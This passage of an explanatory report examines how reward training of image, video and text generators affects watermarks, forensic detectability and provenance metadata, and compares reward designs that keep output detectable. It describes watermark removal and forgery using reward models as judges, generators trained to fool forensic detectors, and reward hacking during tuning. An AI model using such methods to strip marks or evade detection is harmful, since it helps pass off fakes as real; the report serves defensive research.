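In the last case, the network never learned to embed a message. A reward for appearance alone would therefore tend to erase any mark that training could alter. Pixel Seal's mark survives because the training also rewards reading the message correctly, and developers could add a similar term to a generator's reward.

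### How well current marks survive editing

Pixel Seal's reader read 91% of the bits correctly on generated images after the same combination of edits, but only about 70% on video, where video compression replaced image compression. Even 70% can be strong evidence of a watermark. If each bit read from an unmarked file were a fair coin toss, fewer than one file in a billion would match a known 256-bit message on at least 179 bits, or about 70%. Gowal and colleagues warn that real bits don't behave like fair coin tosses, so they measure false positives on large sets of unmarked images.

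Google has watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. It adds the mark after generation mainly so that one system can cover all its current and future generators. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 common types of edit, such as rotation, filters, noise and compression. They set each detector's threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the strongest edits.

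| Mark | Detected, edits of random strength | Detected, strongest edits |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% |
| WAM | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% |
| TrustMark-Q | 78.8% | 68.8% |

In the earlier example of 10,000 uploads that include 100 fakes, the forensic detector flagged 495 real photographs and missed ten fakes. If all the fakes carried SynthID-O, its detector would flag essentially all of them and about ten real photographs.

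Google ran the SynthID-O tests itself, and they cover everyday edits rather than determined attacks. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make removal and forgery difficult for people without inside access to the system.

Attackers have done well against other marks. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. On average, the top five teams in each of its two tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of images while keeping high visual quality. The result predates Pixel Seal, so it doesn't measure the newest methods.

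Abud and colleagues tested 32 marking methods, including Pixel Seal, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring, against 34 kinds of processing and attack. They also added a second mark on top of the first, and some methods that withstand ordinary distortions were highly vulnerable to this overwriting. A high score on everyday edits is therefore weak evidence that a method is secure.

### Reward models as judges for an attacker

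Preference models could also help someone remove a watermark on purpose. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) makes the theoretical case. It defines a watermark as strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without substantially lowering the output's quality. A weak watermark only has to resist a specified set of edits, which is roughly what the SynthID-O and Pixel Seal tests measure.

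Their theorem shows that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge quality. For a prompt $c$ and an output $x$, they can compute a score $Q(c,x)$ between 0 and 1.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A long enough chain of these changes must be able to reach any other high-quality output, and must eventually lose all trace of where it started. Mathematicians call this last property mixing.

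The argument follows a chain of changes that never lets quality fall below its starting level. Once the chain has mixed, the final output $x'$ no longer depends on the secret key behind the watermark. But the detector can flag an output that is independent of the key with probability at most $\varepsilon$, its false positive rate. So, up to a small error from imperfect mixing,

$$P(x' \text{ is not flagged}) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad Q(c,x') \ge Q(c,x)$$

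A trustworthy detector must have a low false positive rate, so most high-quality outputs can't count as marked. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which watermarking method the company uses.

A reward model is an obvious candidate for $Q$. The paper names text-to-image reward models as possible judges and predicts that this assumption will become easier to meet as models improve. If so, a company that releases a better preference model also gives attackers a better judge. Tuning a generator on that model wouldn't by itself remove the generator's mark, because the theorem concerns someone who deliberately alters a finished output.

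The theorem also guarantees only that the attack preserves quality, not meaning. For an essay assignment, the attacker only needs another essay that would get the same grade. But a fake photograph of a particular politician at a particular meeting must still show that scene after it is altered, so the judge would have to check the content as well as the quality. That leaves fewer acceptable pictures for the chain to pass through.

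In practical tests, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks, including Stable Signature, with minor loss of quality. In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues challenged both of the attack's assumptions, but only for text. They asked up to three language models which of two possible originals an edited text came from. In all 4,555 tests, at least one model chose correctly, often after hundreds of edits. The edited texts therefore still depended on their originals, which means the chain of edits hadn't mixed.

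The best automated judge scored 77% on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, when compared with people's decisions about whether edits had preserved quality. Attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, but only about 10% succeeded once people had checked the quality.

The removal rates in this reply are more useful than the slow mixing result. Slow mixing means the proof doesn't apply as it stands, but a watermark can disappear long before a text loses all resemblance to its original. The attacks also relied mainly on a reward model that scored about 70%, rather than on the best judge, so a better judge might raise the success rate.

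The same experiment on images could turn out differently. Image reward models such as HPS often fail to penalise visible artefacts, so an attacker who relied on one could easily produce an unmarked picture with mangled hands.

Preference models can also help forge watermarks. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) estimated the watermark in a single image and copied it to others, using a model trained to prefer clean images over artificially corrupted ones. A forged watermark could make a real photograph look generated.

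### Provenance metadata

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A valid signature shows who issued the record and that nobody has changed the signed content since. It doesn't show that the issuer told the truth, and a file without a record could be either real or generated.

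Preference training can't weaken provenance metadata, because software attaches it after generation and it isn't stored in the pixels. However, Gowal and colleagues note that metadata often disappears by accident and that anyone can remove it deliberately. A screenshot, for instance, creates a new file without the original's metadata.

Losing the metadata doesn't remove a watermark. In August 2026, tools that claimed to remove AI watermarks appeared within days of Anthropic announcing invisible marks in Claude's output. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that many of them focused on metadata or hidden characters. The mark was in the model's choice of words, and removing it would have required substantial rewriting. Nobody could verify the tools' claims, since Anthropic hadn't released its detection method.

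Visible labels are just as easy to remove, and some companies no longer require them. Bonk (2026), in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, reports that Google made its visible mark optional but kept the invisible SynthID mark. Gowal and colleagues recommend combining watermarks with metadata and a searchable database of fingerprints, compact numerical summaries of generated images. A service could then reject a forged watermark if the image matched nothing in the database.

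## Designing rewards that keep output detectable

A developer can train a generator to make better-looking output without rewarding output that escapes detection. So far, researchers have directly tested only one kind of reward that promotes detectability, a reward for a readable watermark, and only in models that write text or code. Support for the other options comes from theory and from experiments that mostly measured image quality.

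| Option | What experiments support | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the absence of named defects | Fewer visible errors in images | That forensic traces survive |
| Audit with held-out detectors | Detectors can reveal differences between tuned versions | Making release depend on the result |
| Reward a readable watermark | Strong marks in text, weaker ones in code | Doing this in an image generator |
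| Limit drift during tuning | Less reward hacking in images and video | That forensic traces survive |
| Publish a detector with each generator | Retrained detectors catch many more fakes | Doing this at every release |

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can protect its watermark without a special reward design by adding the watermark after generation. The choice of reward matters more for accidental traces and for watermarks stored in a model's weights.

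### Reward the absence of named defects

A defect reward checks for specific faults, such as an extra finger, a fused limb or an impossible shadow, rather than comparing how real pictures look. BACON and Krea 2's artefact reward both work this way.

A realism reward can keep changing a generator after a defect reward would have stopped. Under GRPO, if four portraits have no listed defects, a pass-or-fail defect reward gives them all the same score, and the generator learns nothing from comparing them. A realism reward can still score one of them above the others, even if all four are excellent. Training then reinforces whatever makes that portrait more convincing than the rest, which could include the noise and sharpening of a phone camera.

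The reward model should also learn only from generated images. If it learns by comparing fakes with photographs, it can use invisible traces to tell them apart, which effectively makes it a forensic detector. Two generated images usually share these traces, so the traces are a much weaker cue.

Someone has to keep the list of defects up to date, and some problems can't be listed as clear-cut defects. Waxy skin, for example, is a matter of degree. A developer who adds "looks artificial" to the list is rewarding realism again.

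Viewers use malformed hands to spot fakes, so a defect reward makes deception easier. But few customers would accept a generator that draws bad hands on purpose. The reward is meant to preserve evidence that software can detect, not evidence that viewers can see, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

### Keep detectors out of the reward and use them for audits

RealGen's training rewarded images for fooling forensic detectors, and leaving detectors out of the reward removes that direct pressure. But SRPO's images became harder to detect even without a detector in training, so the developer also needs to measure how training affects detectability.

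Before tuning starts, the developer would choose several detectors, a set of prompts and a collection of real photographs, and set each detector's threshold for a fixed false positive rate. The developer would also decide how large a drop in the catch rate should block a release. The base model and every tuned version would then receive the same prompts.

Such an audit needs a fairly large sample. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the base model's images and 85% of the tuned version's. With 100 images from each, the gap is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each, it is about 3.4 standard errors. Setting a threshold for a 1% false positive rate takes more than 1,000 photographs, since that many would produce only about ten false alarms.

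Generating and checking these images takes few resources compared with tuning. A failed audit could be a much bigger burden, because the company might have to delay or discard a version that users like.

A failed audit might mean only that the detectors are out of date. To check, the developer can run the audit twice, first with the existing detectors and then after retraining them on some of the new generator's images. The first run shows how well newsrooms and platforms could detect the generator's images on release day. The second shows how much evidence remains for a detector trained on that generator. If both catch rates fall, tuning has probably removed evidence.

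Audits also become less reliable when they are repeated. If a team makes twenty versions and releases the one that passes, it has selected a version whose images those particular detectors happen to catch. The team should therefore reserve at least one detector for a final check. RealBench comes close to this kind of audit, but no developer seems to have published one as a condition of release.

### Reward a readable watermark

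In an image generator, a watermark reward is mainly useful for marks in the denoising network, which tuning can change.

Suppose GRPO generates four images, and only the one people like best has lost its mark. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes combining several rewards by normalising each one within the group, then adding them with chosen weights. The last two columns show the result with equal weights and with a weight of 0.2 on the mark.

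| Image | Preference score | Mark | Normalised preference | Normalised mark | Equal weights | Mark weighted 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Lost | 1.34 | −1.73 | −0.39 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.7 | Readable | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Readable | −0.45 | 0.58 | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Readable | −1.34 | 0.58 | −0.76 | −1.23 |

With equal weights, training reinforces the second image most and discourages the first, unmarked image. With a weight of 0.2 on the watermark reward, it reinforces the unmarked image most. Once the weight exceeds about 0.39, training reinforces the second image more than the unmarked one, but it still reinforces the unmarked one until the weight reaches about 0.77. A developer could therefore include a watermark reward and still teach the generator to drop the mark.

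Equal weights also have a drawback, because training now slightly reinforces the third image, which has below-average appeal, and discourages the fourth less than preference alone would.

Adding the scores also fails if all four images lose the mark. They tie on the score for the mark, so it contributes nothing, and training reinforces the most attractive unmarked image. A gate avoids this by giving every unmarked image the lowest possible reward, here 0, before normalising. The four images then score −1.45, 1.26, 0.48 and −0.29. If all four lose the mark, they tie at 0 and training reinforces none of them. In their survey, Lamba and colleagues similarly distinguish between treating safety as an explicit constraint and treating it as one more preference. With a gate, though, training slows or stops when marked images become rare.

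Normalising can also exaggerate tiny differences. If the software's confidence in the four marks is 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993, the normalised scores run from −1.34 to 1.34, the same range as the preference scores above. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem with image rewards in general, and reports that leaving out the division by the standard deviation reduced reward hacking. A pass-or-fail watermark score has a similar benefit, because images with readable marks all get the same score.

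Xu, Yao and Liu (2024), in *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models with a detector's score as the reward and kept retraining the detector on the models' latest text. For one of the two tasks, answering questions safely, they gave equal weight to the detector's score and a reward for safe answers. The table compares this method with training only the detector and leaving the language model unchanged.

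| Model and task | AUC, detector only | AUC, both trained | False positives, detector only | False positives, both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, continuing news text | 0.982 | 0.999 | 34.6% | 0.9% |
| OPT-1.3B, safe answers | 0.990 | 1.000 | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, continuing news text | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, safe answers | 0.986 | 0.995 | 17.0% | 3.8% |

The false positive rates are for thresholds that catch 99% of the model's text. Training the language model barely changed AUC, which was already high, but greatly reduced false positives. It raised the safety score slightly for OPT and lowered it slightly for Llama 2.

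These results may not hold in other settings. *MarkTune* excluded this method from its comparisons because, in its tests, the method did not make text meaningfully detectable across datasets when the model chose words by ordinary random sampling.

*MarkTune* uses a reward based on a statistical test. It starts with an earlier method, GaussMark, which adds small secret random changes $\xi$, of typical size $\sigma$, to some of the model's weights. For a text $y$, the detector finds the direction $g(y)$ in which those weights would have to move to make the text more likely under the original model. It then measures how well this direction matches the secret changes:

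$$\psi(y) = \frac{\langle \xi,\, g(y)\rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}$$

If the text doesn't depend on the secret, $\psi$ follows the standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. *MarkTune* then uses $\psi$ as a GRPO reward to strengthen the mark. On passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) that continued news text, the detection rate rose from 79% to 96% for Qwen3-4B and from 71% to 98% for Llama 2 7B. Text quality, by a standard automatic measure, stayed about the same as with GaussMark.

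The usual KL penalty interfered with training the model to carry a stronger watermark, because strengthening the watermark moves the model away from the unmarked original and the penalty pulls it back. With that penalty, the method in *MarkTune* did no better than GaussMark at the same text quality. *MarkTune* instead kept the model close to human-written text or to a stronger model.

**Code.** *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tuned a small programming model with GRPO, using a reward that weighted the watermark detector at 0.4 and success on test cases at 0.6. It also retrained the detector during tuning. The table shows how often the model's first attempt passed all the tests and how well the detector recognised its programs.

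| Benchmark | Passed before | Passed after | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 55.2% | 58.2% | 0.73 |
| MBPP | 52.5% | 53.4% | 0.91 |
| HumanEval+ | 48.8% | 52.4% | 0.71 |
| MBPP+ | 65.3% | 66.2% | 0.77 |

The marked model had higher pass rates than the original, but its mark was weak on three of the four benchmarks. Two other methods, which bias the choice of words during generation, had higher AUCs on those three but broke many more programs. The marked model's higher pass rates probably come from the reward for passing tests, which the original model had not received. The team would need a version trained on the tests alone to measure how the mark itself affects pass rates.

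Developers have trained image generators to watermark their output, but with ordinary training losses. *Dynamic watermarks in images generated by diffusion models* (2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on both normal images and watermark examples, with a weight that balances the two. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* trains the denoising network to embed a message given in the prompt. Nobody seems to have published an image generator tuned on both a preference reward and a watermark reward.

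A generator could also learn to add marks that the detection software can read but that are easy to erase. To discourage this, a developer can crop, compress or blur each image before checking for the mark. The earlier results on watermark removal still apply, so such a reward protects against accidental loss much better than against a determined attacker.

### Limit drift from the base model

If tuning barely changes a generator, existing detectors should keep working. The KL penalty can guarantee this only if it keeps the divergence very small. At a divergence of 0.02, the earlier bound implies that any detector, current or future, that catches 90% of the base model's images must catch at least 80% of the tuned model's at the same threshold.

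Staying close to the base model also limits improvement. *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking in an image generator but did not perform as well as the paper's own method without the penalty.

The penalty may not even prevent visible damage. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tuned a video generator with a strong KL penalty. The measured divergence levelled off, but unrealistic noise textures still appeared later in training. They argue that this happens because the penalty relies on the base model's predictions for half-finished videos from the tuned generator. These videos can look unlike anything the base model was trained on, which makes its predictions unreliable. Divergence can also level off at a high value.

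**Real or synthetic data.** Ye and colleagues propose DDRL, which keeps the generator close to a stored dataset. Each update rewards the better outputs in a group, as GRPO does, and also continues ordinary denoising training on the dataset. The ideal result is

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{data}}(x \mid c)\; e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

This is the usual formula for perfect tuning, with the dataset in place of the base model. If the reward depends only on appearance, images that look alike keep the mix of invisible traces found in the dataset, so the choice of data determines how detectable the output is. In the earlier worked example, perfect tuning against flaws would leave the trace in at least 82.5% of images if the dataset came from the base model, but in only about 5% if it consisted of photographs. In theory, training on real data therefore removes the evidence, though in practice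 an unchanged decoder would probably leave some traces.

DDRL seems to protect visible quality. The team tested it on two sizes of NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 video generator, with about 9,600 human comparisons. Voters preferred DDRL to the base model and to two versions of GRPO in all eight settings. In one setting, DanceGRPO reached a higher reward than DDRL, 0.72 against 0.60, but voters preferred DDRL by 10.5 percentage points.

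In a test on images, DDRL used the base model's own output as its dataset, the setup that should best preserve traces. Training on a reward for legible lettering raised the lettering score from 0.57 to 0.82, close to the 0.85 that both versions of GRPO reached. Voters preferred DDRL's images to those from the two GRPO versions by 22 and 53 points. Keeping a generator close to its own earlier output may therefore do little harm to its performance.

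**Uncertainty penalties.** GARDO, from He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the least trustworthy rewards. It finds them by comparing the training reward with two other reward models. If the training reward is for lettering, and an image beats 95% of its batch on that but only 20% and 30% on the other two models, its uncertainty is 0.95 minus the average of the other two scores, 0.25, which gives 0.70. GARDO also rewards variety and regularly replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator.

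He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps to produce legible lettering. They measured general quality with HPSv3, which they had not used in training.

| Training | Lettering score | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 |

With GARDO, the generator learned lettering almost as well as with unrestricted training and avoided the loss of quality. But GARDO looks weaker than an ordinary KL penalty for preserving forensic traces. Its two extra reward models score aesthetics and general preference, so they may not flag an attractive image that has lost its traces. Replacing the reference model also lets small changes add up. Ten replacements, each allowing a total variation distance of 0.05, could move the generator up to 0.5 from its starting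 point.

A developer could add a watermark reader to the comparison, so that the penalty applies to images with a high reward and an unreadable watermark. A forensic detector could play the same role, but it would then not be independent enough for the final audit. No one seems to have published a test of either version.

The main experiments on DDRL and GARDO measured rewards, human preference and variety, but not forensic detection. Ye and colleagues found that when a tuned generator's denoising error rose by more than 10%, its outputs usually showed reward hacking. A rise that large could be a warning sign that prompts an early audit.

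### Publish a detector with each generator

The developer of a new generator can produce as many training examples as a detector needs before anyone else has seen its output. Detectors retrained on images from recent generators caught far more fakes than their older versions did, so a detector released on the same day as the generator could close much of the gap in detection.

When Xu and colleagues trained only the detector and left the generator unchanged, AUC was at least 0.98 in all four tests. But at a 99% catch rate, the detector flagged between 1.3% and 34.6% of human text, so its developer would need to choose a cautious threshold and publish the error rates.

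Such a detector may also need retraining for every version of the generator. Xu and colleagues say it is unclear whether a detector trained with one version of a model would work after the weights change. The detector may be less accurate on text from other generators, too. When they tested their OPT detector on news text from Llama 2, its AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.905. Adding Llama 2 examples to the training data restored the AUC.

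People who want to avoid detection can use a public detector as a training reward, as RealGen did with existing detectors. A developer can reduce this risk by offering the detector as an online service with a query limit, and by keeping a second, private detector to check whether evasion is spreading. But an online service is harder for outsiders to audit, and patient users could still collect its scores.

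### Incentives and legal duties

Customers want realistic images, so companies have little reason to preserve visible flaws. An invisible watermark is easier to accept because it hardly changes the picture. The accidental traces a generator leaves don't bother ordinary customers either, but customers don't pay for them, and a company that rewards realism may remove some without noticing.

Open models are harder to protect because anyone can retune them with a different reward, sometimes within minutes, as SRPO showed. A mark in the weights can survive some common changes. *MarkTune*'s mark remained detectable after the team compressed the weights, removed some of them or merged the model with another, but those changes don't target the mark. The original developer's choice of reward therefore protects the standard release and many casual copies, but not a version that someone retrains to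 evade detection.

EU law now gives companies a reason to add marks even if customers don't ask for them. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, but the 2026 Digital Omnibus gave generators already on the market a few extra months to comply.

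California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that recognises their own system's output. They must also require licensees, by contract, to keep the generator's ability to add the disclosure. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026.

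China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on several kinds of generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks in the content itself but don't require them, although metadata is much easier to lose than a watermark.

None of these laws explicitly requires a developer to preserve accidental forensic traces. A company could add the required mark and still train its generator to fool forensic detectors. If someone then removed the mark, investigators would have less evidence left to identify the output as fake.
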